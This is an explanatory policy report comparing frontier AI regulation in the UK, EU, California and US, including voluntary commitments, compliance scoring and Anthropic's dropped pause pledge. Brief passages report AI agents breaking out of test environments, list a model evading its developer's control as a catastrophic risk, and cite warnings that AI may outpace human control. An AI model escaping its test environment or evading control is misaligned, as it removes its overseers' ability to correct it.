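# Binding Regulation of Frontier AI Developers and Coordination Among AI Regulators

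## What is being regulated, and the three choices every regime makes

Frontier AI regulation concerns the small group of companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Governments disagree about whether to place legal duties on these companies, how detailed those duties should be, and who should enforce them. The European Union and California have passed laws, while the White House has a voluntary agreement with six firms. Britain's governing party promised binding rules in its 2024 manifesto but had not legislated by early December 2026.

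People who favour legal duties usually begin with rare and very large harms. California's 2025 law SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI legislation as *California SB 53* (2025), classes a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Examples include expert-level help with a biological weapon and a model that evades its developer's control. Other proponents worry more about harm that is already happening. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), from the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, concentrates on discrimination, loss of privacy and the lack of any remedy for people whom an AI system has wronged.

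Opponents answer that duties on developers would slow a technology that governments are counting on for growth, and would write into law assumptions about systems that nobody yet understands well. In a smaller country, a company may also leave the market rather than comply, a risk that *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a study of British AI policy, concedes although it favours regulation. Experts disagree about how probable the severe harms are, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges, so neither side can settle the matter by comparing expected harms with expected costs.

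### Frontier models, developers and deployers

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data so that people can adapt it to many tasks. Bommasani and colleagues reserve "frontier model" for the most capable of these. That definition is clear enough for informal use, but a statute needs a more precise one so that companies can know in advance whether it covers them.

Legislators have therefore mostly relied on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), as a rough guide to how capable it will be. Under California's SB 53, a frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. The EU's threshold for general-purpose models "with systemic risk" is 10^25, a tenth of that, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would fall in the EU category but not the Californian one.

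The company that trains a frontier model is its developer. A deployer, such as a bank that puts a chatbot on its website, uses the model or builds it into a product or service without having trained it. Legal texts do not use these words consistently. Under *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act, a "provider" develops a model or system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name, while a "deployer" uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. A company that builds a medical app on a model it bought and sells the app under its own brand is therefore a provider of that app in EU law, although it did not train the model. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) identifies six main categories of actor in the Act. In California's SB 53, a developer "deploys" a model by making it available to outsiders, unless it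 does so mainly for development or evaluation.

### The stages at which a rule can apply

The earliest stage is training. A government might require notice of a large training run, require security against theft of the model, or claim the power to stop the run.

Developers use and test their models internally before releasing them to customers. A rule that applies only from release does not cover a model that is still being tested. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) had recently broken out of test environments.

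A developer releases a model by giving outsiders access to it. The developer can sell access over the internet and can later shut that access off. Or it can publish the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Anyone can then copy the weights, and nobody can reliably recall the copies.

The last stage is use by others, such as in a bank, in a hospital or on a phone. One law can cover several stages. Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a qualifying training run. The largest developers must send the state regular summaries of the risks they find in internal use, and every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model.

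### Why sector regulators see only part of the picture

Most countries already regulate the last stage through authorities they set up for other purposes. This is declared policy in Britain, where a 2023 white paper left AI to existing regulators. In April 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, repeated in an answer that the government wants to regulate the "vast majority" of AI systems at the point of use (*Artificial Intelligence: Safety*, Parallel Parliament). The approach makes good sense for a credit-scoring tool, because it has a single use that an existing regulator already oversees.

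A general-purpose model is harder to assign to a regulator. The same model might run a bank's customer assistant, a hospital's note-taking software and a school's maths tutor. If it learned in training to invent figures confidently, the financial regulator might notice wrong interest rates and the health regulator wrong doses. Each could press the organisation it oversees, but would have little reason to hear of the other's case. The company that could fix both faults by retraining the model is neither a bank nor a hospital, so it may fall outside both regulators' authority.

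Ritchie and colleagues argue that developers know more than their customers about what a model can do, and that only developers can change the training data or teach the model to refuse a dangerous request. They also argue, in what they call a more speculative point, that if most of the economy comes to run on a few models, one flaw could cause trouble everywhere at once. Governments supervise the largest banks directly for roughly the same reason.

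Three British regulators described the limits of their powers over AI in February 2026, in oral evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' inquiry *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026). Andrew Breeze of Ofcom, the communications regulator, said that its powers apply to the deployment and particular uses of AI, within the sectors that Parliament has given it. Some AI chatbots and image generators had turned out to be at the edge of that remit or outside it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, has a broader remit. William Malcolm told the committee that it covers the whole economy and includes the training of models, but only where someone is processing personal data. Neither the ICO nor the Equality and Human Rights Commission has the power to approve or reject new AI products before they go on sale.

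Breeze also said that nothing outside the three bodies' remits came immediately to mind. A few months earlier, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, had told the same committee that the UK regulates AI "only incidentally and not well", Computer Weekly reported. They can both be right, because the three regulators together cover a great many uses but still leave gaps. For example, a model can explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous without involving any personal data, broadcast or job applicant, and the criminal law deals with the person who acts on the answer, after the fact.

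In other fields, governments routinely regulate both a technology and its uses, as Ritchie and colleagues point out in response to the common argument that they should regulate only uses. A drug company must show that a medicine is safe enough to sell, and a doctor must still prescribe it properly. Aircraft makers, airlines and pilots each have their own duties. Breeze framed the choice for the committee as whether to treat AI like a general-purpose technology such as electricity, which Breeze said governments do not typically regulate so directly, or more like pharmaceuticals. Electricity is itself highly regulated, so it is a poor example for the lighter approach. These comparisons show that rules for makers and rules for users can coexist. They help less in deciding what the makers' rules should contain, because frontier models, unlike medicines, do not come to a regulator with a stated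 purpose.

### Three separate choices

Whichever stage a government picks, it has three further decisions to make.

Every regime makes three choices. The first is whether its rules are binding. A binding obligation is a legal duty, and breaching it can bring a penalty or an order from a court or regulator. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that is not itself legally enforceable. The second choice is how specific the rules are. A general principle sets the result a firm must achieve and lets the firm choose the method, whereas a specific rule specifies the test, document or deadline. The third is whether one central body oversees the regime or many bodies share the work.

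Regimes combine these three choices freely, although public debate tends to bundle them, so that "regulation" suggests detailed binding law under a powerful agency and "light touch" suggests loose promises that no particular body oversees. Data protection law, for example, is principles-based, as Malcolm told MPs and peers, but it binds everyone who handles personal data. One of its principles, data minimisation, limits firms to the personal data that they need. The ICO can enforce this principle even though, he said, how it applies to an AI model is an open question, since one might argue that a model with more information treats people more fairly.

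The opposite combination exists too. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order under which, as Fortune (2026) reported, the federal government may vet the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release. That names a stage, a subject and a time limit, yet a developer is free to decline. (Outsiders could not judge the finer detail: ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) was still asking the President in September to publish the framework behind the order.)

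California's law requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, but the developer decides most of what goes in it. Legislative staff at the California State Assembly said an earlier version of the law set no particular standards for these frameworks. Brookings, a Washington think tank, describes the law as an attempt to make years of voluntary company commitments enforceable by the state.

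A central regulator does not have to rely on detailed rules. Ritchie and colleagues want a single regulator for the most advanced AI development, with enforcement powers and broad requirements on safety, cybersecurity and transparency.

### Regulators, coordinating bodies and testing institutes

Proposals for "an AI body" can mean very different things, depending on what the body may do to a company that says no.

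A regulator, such as the ICO, has legal powers over firms. Malcolm told the committee that new legislation would let the ICO demand technical reports and compel witnesses. A coordinating body helps regulators share expertise and avoid contradicting one another, but does not itself enforce rules against firms. Britain has had one since 2020, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which brings together Ofcom, the ICO and the competition and financial regulators. The equality commission has worked with it on a one-off project about fairness. Even so, the Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in September 2026 that no single body coordinates the regulation of AI.

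A testing institute examines models and reports what it finds. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has more than 100 technical specialists, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament (Narayan, 2026). It depends on developers' cooperation. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote that AISI "is not a regulator", and that such cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before release or any action if the institute and the company disagree about the model's safety.

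### Four regimes compared

The table shows how four regimes make the three choices. The UK has two rows because British law binds many users of AI, while developers of frontier models deal with the government voluntarily.

| Regime | Binding or voluntary | General or specific | One body or many |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, frontier developers | Voluntary | General: ministers ask for transparency and cooperation with testing | One testing institute (AISI), no regulator |
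| UK, uses of AI | Binding, under existing laws | Mostly general principles, with more detail in some sectors | Many regulators |
| EU AI Act | Binding | Specific duties that vary with the actor's role and the level of risk | The Commission's AI Office for general-purpose models, national authorities for most other systems |
| California, SB 53 | Binding, with civil penalties | Specific about what to publish and report, open about safety standards | Two existing state offices: one receives reports, the other enforces |
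| White House Accord | Voluntary | Specific about company structure, open about test methods | No government-appointed auditor; companies work with outside evaluators |

In California, developers report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the Attorney General enforces the penalties (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The state created no new agency for this purpose. Signatories to the White House Accord of September 2026 agreed to four layers of control: technical safeguards, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord prescribes no single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). On paper, the companies have accepted more definite internal arrangements under a voluntary accord than binding data protection principles require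 of most British firms.

The first British row is the most likely to change. The Joint Committee on Human Rights has called for an AI bill and a new regulator to protect people's rights wherever AI is in use. The business committee also wants a bill, and a regulator separate from AISI that could delay or prohibit a model's deployment, according to the Society for Computers & Law's summary, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Narayan told Parliament in October that the country could not rely solely on AI companies to assess and manage the risks. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement under which developers would report incidents quickly and independent experts would check their work. 10 Downing Street's release, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, records him only asking the companies to be transparent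 and responsible, and offering AISI's help in evaluating their models.

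## The case for existing regulators applying shared principles

Britain chose its present arrangement deliberately. In March 2023, under Rishi Sunak's Conservative government, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which runs AI policy, published the white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It asked existing regulators to apply five principles to AI, each in its own field, and proposed no new regulator. Labour has kept this approach for most uses of AI since it took office in 2024, so it has defenders in both main parties.

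### Five principles without a statute

The principles are safety, security and robustness; appropriate transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. Most are familiar from other kinds of regulation. Contestability and redress means that people an AI system has treated wrongly should be able to challenge the decision and get a remedy.

The shared principles are deliberately general. Fairness means something different in a mortgage decision than in ranking patients for a scan, so the government left each regulator to work out what fairness requires under the laws it already enforces. Some regulators started within a year. The ICO added fairness to its guidance on AI and data protection, and the competition authority reviewed the market for foundation models, according to DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), the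 government's response to its consultation.

No law requires regulators to apply the principles. Michelle Donelan, then the science secretary, explained in her *2023 Statement on the Artificial Intelligence Regulation White Paper* that ministers wanted to test the framework and adjust it as they went because AI was moving so fast. They expected they might later need to place a legal duty on regulators to have "due regard" to the principles. Many respondents to the consultation saw benefits in such a duty, but in February 2024 DSIT decided to hold off and keep the question under review.

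Existing laws still bind the companies that use AI, but regulators apply the principles voluntarily. A regulator that never considered contestability would not breach any duty.

### Keeping the regulators in step

Gina Neff, a professor of responsible AI at Queen Mary University of London, said in New Statesman's *Does the UK need an AI Act?* (2025) that 90 regulators were involved, and called the arrangement a stop-gap. With that many regulators, some will duplicate each other's work, and some risks will fall outside every regulator's remit.

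DSIT accepted in 2024 that regulators could not deal with AI by acting in isolation, and it had begun to build a "central function" inside the department. A new team would monitor risks across the economy, keep a register of them for regulators and government departments to share, and look for risks that fell between regulators' remits. DSIT also promised to review whether regulators had the powers they needed, set up a steering committee by spring 2024, and spend £10 million on regulators' skills and tools. It asked a number of regulators to publish their plans for AI by the end of April that year.

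The funding was small for the task. Split equally among 90 regulators, £10 million comes to about £110,000 each, which might pay for one or two specialists for a year. DSIT meant to fund the most promising projects instead, but that would have left most regulators with little or nothing.

Some coordination happens outside the department, through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, whose members are Ofcom, the ICO, the competition regulator and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). In 2024 the forum launched the AI and Digital Hub, a pilot advice service for innovators who need to know which rules apply to a product before they release it. A start-up whose chatbot gives personalised investment tips, for instance, has questions for both the data protection regulator and the financial regulator, and wants consistent answers.

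The forum is useful, but it covers only four regulators, and the medicines regulator and the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) are not among them. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 that Ofcom shares an office with the ICO and talks to it very regularly, and that it has "different intensities of relationship" with the others. William Malcolm of the ICO described a similar limit in the ICO's sandbox, where firms develop new products with the regulator's guidance. The sandbox has run for five years, but it deals only with questions for the ICO, and companies complain that they want answers from all the regulators. Malcolm supported work on sandboxes run jointly by several regulators.

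### The argument for regulating uses

Defenders of the approach argue that the danger of an AI system depends mostly on where and how people use it. A language model that is harmless when it suggests a recipe is risky when it advises on an insulin dose. DSIT concluded in 2024 that, for the large majority of systems, rules about particular uses would work better than rules about technologies.

Narayan, the AI minister, developed this point in evidence given on 25 February 2026 and published in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). He said the law on discrimination or privacy does not distinguish between an AI model and an older technique such as linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. An employer who rejects candidates unlawfully is liable either way. One advantage of this approach is that courts and regulators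 need not decide what counts as AI before they can protect people.

Facial recognition shows the strengths and limits of regulating how AI is used. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the EHRC, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights about a Home Office report on the algorithm that searches the police national database. The report found false matches in up to 9.9% of cases for black women. She also said that police in London have used live facial recognition much more in areas with larger ethnic minority populations. That disparity comes from decisions about where to put the cameras, so regulating use would catch it easily, while even a perfectly accurate algorithm would not fix it. Rules on camera placement would not fix the false matches, however, and regulating use would catch those only if someone examined the software.

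Another argument is that existing regulators have the relevant expertise. Baroness Lloyd, a minister in DSIT and the business department, told the House of Lords on 4 June 2026 that regulators understand the risks, consumers and competition in the markets they oversee (Hansard, 2026). In January the government had written to 19 of them to ask how they would enable safe innovation with AI. Lord Markham, a Conservative, argued in the same debate that no single AI regulator could cover business, health, education, defence and the media, and that making each regulator responsible for AI in its own area would be more manageable.

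There is some evidence that regulators are doing this. In September 2026 the FCA published a review of how financial firms are preparing for frontier models with cyber capabilities. According to TLT (2026), a law firm's monthly briefing, the review found that these models uncover software flaws faster than many firms can respond, and that the benefit to a firm depends more on its controls and human oversight than on which model it buys. A general AI agency might have struggled to judge how well a bank patches its systems. But the FCA's advice concerns what banks should do about the models, and it is not the FCA's job to decide whether developers should have released models with those skills.

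Critics often complain that the system is inconsistent. In a reply recorded in Hansard, Lloyd pointed out that Parliament has given regulators different aims, which in energy, for example, include cutting carbon emissions. Consistency is therefore not always the most important thing. Lord Holmes, the Conservative peer who had called the debate, had also asked what happens in a field with no competent regulator, but Lloyd did not answer that part of his question.

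A final argument, made by DSIT in 2024, is that binding measures introduced too soon could miss the real risks, become obsolete or stifle innovation. Lord Young of Acton told the Lords that red tape favours large companies with compliance departments over smaller rivals.

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 aged quickly. It applies to services where users interact with each other, search services and pornography providers, so an AI chatbot that neither connects users nor searches the live internet may fall outside it. Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the Act already covered most of the risk from chatbots, but that the government had found a potential gap and, within three years of the Act, was seeking powers in another bill to close it.

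Data protection law, which rests on principles, has lasted better. Malcolm said its principles had held up as technology changed, although he admitted that the right to deletion is hard to apply when a trained model cannot delete the data. The comparison still suggests that early legislation causes problems mainly when it sets narrow definitions and detailed rules, so those problems are a much weaker reason to keep general principles out of statute.

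Lord Harper, a minister in the government that wrote the white paper, seems to agree. In the June debate he opposed a single AI regulator and backed shared principles, which regulators would weigh against their existing duties on growth and innovation. But he wanted a relatively short law giving regulators a duty to adopt the principles. He asked the government to move quickly, so that Parliament would not spend seven years discussing the legislation, as he said it had with the Online Safety Act. His version is stronger than the government's because it keeps the expertise and flexibility that ministers value and stops a busy regulator from setting the principles aside.

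Japan has passed a similarly light law. Its AI Promotion Act of May 2025 created a headquarters of ministers, under the Prime Minister, to plan and coordinate AI policy. Companies are expected to cooperate with the government's measures, but the Act sets no fines for those that do not. Britain's central function, by comparison, rests on departmental decisions that a later minister could reverse without asking Parliament. But neither a Japanese-style law nor Harper's duty would give regulators much new power over the companies that build frontier models. A duty to apply principles governs how a regulator uses its existing authority, without extending that authority to anyone new.

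### What the regulators cannot do

The approach's greatest weakness is the regulators' limited authority. Neither the EHRC nor the ICO can block a new AI product before its launch, and Ofcom's powers begin at deployment. When Baroness Chakrabarti of the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked about this in February, Malcolm said that organisations must consult the ICO about some high-risk uses of personal data, but that the ICO has "no veto as such".

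Three weeks later, Chakrabarti put a similar question to Narayan, who could name only one obvious case of conditions that apply in advance, the rules on automated decisions about people. He told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that in most areas regulators check compliance after release, as they do with other technologies. For risks before release, he relied on AISI's testing. This division of labour is reasonable as long as developers cooperate. But AISI's testing has no legal force, unlike the regulators' checks, and it is the only stage of British oversight designed to catch a dangerous model before the public gets it.

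Checking afterwards works well enough for many harms. For example, a bank can repay a customer whom its software overcharged. But checking afterwards works badly when the damage is very large or irreversible, and those are the cases that lead most people to worry about frontier models.

Even for ordinary harms, the law may hold the wrong company liable. In 2024, DSIT illustrated this with a fictional accountancy firm, Count Your Pennies Ltd, which buys a recruitment tool from a British software company. The software company built the tool on a foundation model that a developer abroad had trained on biased employment records. A well-qualified applicant, Ms Smith, is rejected and brings a discrimination claim. Under equality law, it is difficult to hold anyone liable except the accountancy firm, which knew least about the bias and cannot retrain the model. The firm can stop using the tool,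 but the developer can keep supplying the same model to everyone else.

DSIT concluded from examples like this that developers of highly capable general-purpose systems faced the least clear legal responsibilities, although their systems presented some of the greatest potential risk. The Conservative government made this assessment in the same document in which it defended its decision not to legislate yet.

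Funding is another constraint. Stephenson told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the government set the EHRC's budget at £17.1 million in 2012, then the minimum for its legal functions, and had frozen it since. She described this as a 35% cut over ten years. The commission had meanwhile taken on new work, including gender pay gap reporting, and expected only a small cost-of-living increase in the coming year. The government had said it would talk to regulators about their future AI needs before its spending review, but Stephenson said this did not happen for the EHRC.

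Her account does not hold for all regulators. Breeze said that Ofcom had the resources to keep up, with around 100 technology experts and around 60 specialists in AI and machine learning. Malcolm said that the ICO could always use more money but worked within what it had. So some regulators have the expertise that ministers praise, but others have little of it, including the one responsible for equality law, which applies across the economy.

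The difference matters to people with small claims. Stephenson described an Uber Eats driver who could not log on to work because facial recognition software failed to recognise him. His only clear way to complain was to go to court, which he could not have afforded without the EHRC's help. A principle of contestability and redress does little for someone in his position unless a regulator has the staff to take up the case.

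Coverage is uneven too. Stephenson regarded healthcare as well regulated, so her commission could work through the health regulators. She was more worried about social security and criminal justice. She cited the tax authority's use of AI to look for people who had claimed child benefit after leaving the country. Of the people identified, 63% had not left permanently. Her first request was for the government to properly fund existing regulators and their work together. She thought some areas might then need additional rules.

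The government has not produced a full list of gaps, so it is hard to know how many there are. In 2024 DSIT promised to review the gaps in regulators' powers. Two years later the Labour MP Chi Onwurah asked Narayan whether anyone had finished a gap analysis for AI. He replied that he had not seen a single review of that kind. He said the government looked at one type of harm at a time and acted when it found a problem, as with chatbots. He could not say whether regulators outside his department's responsibilities had checked for gaps of their own.

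Looking for gaps one harm at a time makes some sense if harm depends on use, but it tends to find them only after someone has been harmed. Gaia Marcus, the director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, has warned that "wait and see" turns into "whack-a-mole", according to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech* (2026), an opinion article arguing for legislation. Her description fits the chatbot case quite well: ministers did respond, but they had to seek new powers from Parliament to do so.

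### The promised bill

In its 2024 white paper response, DSIT defended the status quo but also set out a case for binding requirements on the small number of developers building the most capable general-purpose models, while sector regulators continued to deal with how AI was used. It expected every country to need such laws eventually. Before legislating, the government would have to doubt that all the relevant companies would carry out their voluntary measures effectively, conclude that existing legal powers could not deal with the risks, and be confident that new duties would reduce those risks significantly without unduly damaging innovation and competition.

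Labour went further in its manifesto that summer and promised binding regulation. The King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the government's legislative plans, softened the commitment slightly, saying ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. According to Computer Weekly, people expected a draft bill by the end of 2024, but none appeared, and a consultation that the government had signalled for late 2025 had not begun by the following spring.

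Over the same period, DSIT's public position moved back towards the existing framework. While Keir Starmer was Prime Minister, more than 100 parliamentarians called for stricter rules. The department insisted that regulators already covered AI and that its approach could keep pace, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. Rupam Davé, of the law firm Lewis Silkin, suspected American influence. *AI Report Card Update!* (Davé, 2026) describes a "Washington effect", in which governments elsewhere became less willing to pass new AI laws once the United States signalled caution. This explanation is plausible, but Davé inferred it from the timing, not from an account from inside the government.

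The King's Speech of May 2026 contained no AI bill. Ministers instead announced a bill on regulation and growth, with powers to let businesses across the economy test new products in sandboxes. In the Lords debate a few weeks later, Lord Watson of Invergowrie, a Labour peer, asked why the government had dropped its commitment on the most powerful models, and Lord Harper pressed Lloyd again on the change of approach. According to Hansard, she replied that AI is a general-purpose technology, that regulators know their sectors, and that Britain already regulates AI through laws such as the Online Safety Act.

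This is a good reason to leave hospitals' use of AI to health regulators. But Watson was asking about a promise that concerned only the few companies that develop the most powerful models. A government could impose binding rules on those companies without changing the role of any sector regulator, and DSIT had described this combination in 2024. Lloyd's answer explains why Britain does not want a single regulator for all AI, but it does not explain the decision about frontier developers.

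The government's tone has changed since Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026. In September, after the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a bill, a government spokesperson said that ministers should not assume the existing framework would always be sufficient. Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) took this as a sign that rules for frontier developers were possible. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

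For now, Burnham has put most of his public effort into the international agreement he proposed on 30 November. He told a committee of MPs that day that controlling AI would be the main goal of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He hopes leaders will sign a compact at the G20 summit in November 2027, but he accepted that the world could not wait until then to act, according to the Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

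Burnham was relying on a letter from AISI. The institute wrote that current safety techniques have significant limitations, and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems. It stressed that it was very uncertain, but believed AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it.

The letter gives mixed support for legislation under the conditions DSIT set in 2024. It weakens the argument that existing arrangements are enough, since sector regulators cannot supervise most of what happens inside a frontier developer and AISI can examine only what the companies let it see. But if nobody knows which safety techniques will work, ministers cannot be confident that they are writing the right ones into law. They could still require developers to report what they find and give outsiders access to check it, because neither duty depends on knowing which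 techniques work. A G20 compact might commit governments to imposing such duties, but Parliament would have to pass a law before any British regulator could enforce them.

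## The case for voluntary commitments and industry self-regulation

Supporters of voluntary commitments argue that, because safety techniques are uncertain, developers should set their own safety rules for now and agree to checks by governments and outside experts. The largest American developers have made such commitments since 2023, and Britain still relies on them.

### Knowledge, speed and access

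Ritchie and colleagues treat developers' knowledge of their own models as a reason to regulate developers, but it can also be a reason to let them write the rules. A developer's staff can test a model during training, and they know which safeguards they tried and abandoned. Legislators writing a technical standard would have to get most of this information from the companies, and some of it would be out of date before the law took effect.

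Companies can also correct their mistakes faster. Anthropic published its first safety policy in September 2023 and had revised it four times by February 2026, when it issued version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Google DeepMind (2025) updated its framework in September 2025 and added a new kind of capability level seven months later. Parliament cannot amend a law that quickly, as the Online Safety Act showed.

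Legal duties can also lead a company to focus on reducing its legal risk. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) mostly criticize voluntary commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, but they accept that such commitments let companies try different methods and pursue goals other than reducing legal risk. For instance, a safety team might describe a worrying test result more frankly if the company's lawyers do not expect a regulator to use it against the company.

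The same reasoning applies to access. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic let researchers from AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, work on their models for about a year, and that the researchers found vulnerabilities the companies had not known about. Neither company was required to give them access. If the testers could also impose fines, a company might show them only what the law required.

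Voluntary commitments can also be useful even if they lead to binding law, because legislators can build on safety frameworks that companies have already written and tried to follow. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of Anthropic's policy by the British research centre GovAI, credits such frameworks with providing a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

### The White House and Seoul commitments

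In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies agreed to have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find weaknesses, a practice called red-teaming. They also promised to protect model weights from theft, share information about risks, and report publicly on what their models could and could not do. The promises were to last until regulations covering the same issues came into force.

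Some of the wording was vague. For example, the companies committed "generally" to protecting children, without saying what would count as doing so.

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were more specific. The British and South Korean governments persuaded 16 companies to sign them, including Zhipu.ai from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to set thresholds at which a risk became intolerable. If a company could not keep a risk below its threshold, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also allowed companies to change their approach if they publicly explained why.

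Even some who welcomed the Seoul commitments did not think they would be enough. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them. Dan Hendrycks, then a safety adviser to xAI, said the commitments helped lay the foundation for domestic regulation.

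A safety framework works as a set of if-then rules. Suppose a company decides that a model able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon would be too dangerous to release without strong safeguards. The company picks a test that measures progress towards that ability and sets a score that triggers action. It also decides in advance how secure the weights of a model that reaches that score must be, and how reliably the model must refuse dangerous requests. If the safeguards are not ready when a model reaches the score, the company stops until they are. The trigger score should be somewhat below the dangerous level, because a model's abilities can jump between tests.

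### How well companies kept their promises

Wang and colleagues broke the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. Two researchers independently scored each of the 16 companies on what it had made public by the end of 2024, and the whole team settled disagreements. The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple scored 13%.

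The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. That the companies closest to the frontier did best is fairly encouraging for defenders of self-regulation. But even these companies did poorly on some of the promises that matter most for severe risks. No company earned full marks for protecting its model weights, and 11 scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US institute test their models. By contrast, every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps to market them.

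These scores measure disclosure, so they could understate or overstate how well a company behaves. A company with excellent but secret security would score zero on security. Some companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and video because they made no models that produced either. The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed anything, because nobody measured what the companies were doing beforehand. Wang and colleagues point out that the White House set up no way to monitor the commitments.

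The main Seoul promise is easier to check, because a company has either published a framework or not. In February 2025 the campaign group The Midas Project (2025) found that most of the 16 signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had failed to meet every part of the promise. Some then caught up, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists 12 companies with published policies by December 2025. Ten of them were among the original 16 signatories, so six still had no published policy about ten months after the deadline. Four more companies had joined since Seoul, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counted eight of the 20 without a framework, including all three Chinese signatories.

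*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and left it unclear who would make the final decision. Seven of the 12 gave internal auditors no role.

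Aviation and nuclear power are demanding standards for such a young field, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, and a company may behave better than its framework requires. It may be fairer to compare the frameworks with the best that companies have already done. A company that adopted the strongest practices found across the 12 frameworks would score 54%, three times the median, so not knowing what to write doesn't fully explain the low scores.

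### Anthropic's pause pledge

The most serious test of a framework comes when following it would put a company behind its rivals. Anthropic's original policy set out safety levels, each with its own safeguards. The company promised to pause if it could not put the next level's safeguards in place before its models reached that level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy as requiring Anthropic "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind.

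Anthropic removed this pledge in version 3.0. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The new policy relies more on published plans and risk reports, some of which are reviewed by outsiders. Anthropic (2026) presented the changes as a way to keep what had worked and to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

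One member of Anthropic's staff defended the decision in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that the company had always been able to revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This is a fair defence against the charge of bad faith, but it also means that the pledge was weakest in the situation where people would most want to rely on it, with a competitor racing ahead and the safeguards not ready.

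Companies can revise voluntary promises quickly, which helps when a test turns out to be badly designed but also lets them drop a promise that has become expensive to keep. The Seoul commitments do little to prevent this. Anthropic had promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not control, but the commitments also let signatories change their approach if they publicly explained why, which Anthropic did.

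Anthropic's explanation is also an argument for common rules. A company that would lose too much by pausing alone might be willing to pause if an arrangement held its rivals to the same terms. According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulatory input.

### Testing by agreement

AISI's work with American companies is the strongest evidence that cooperation gives governments access. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reported that AISI was among the first organisations outside the United States to test Anthropic's original Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding security flaws. The EU had a binding AI law and Britain did not, but the EU's cybersecurity agency got access to a Mythos model only in September 2026, after months of negotiation.

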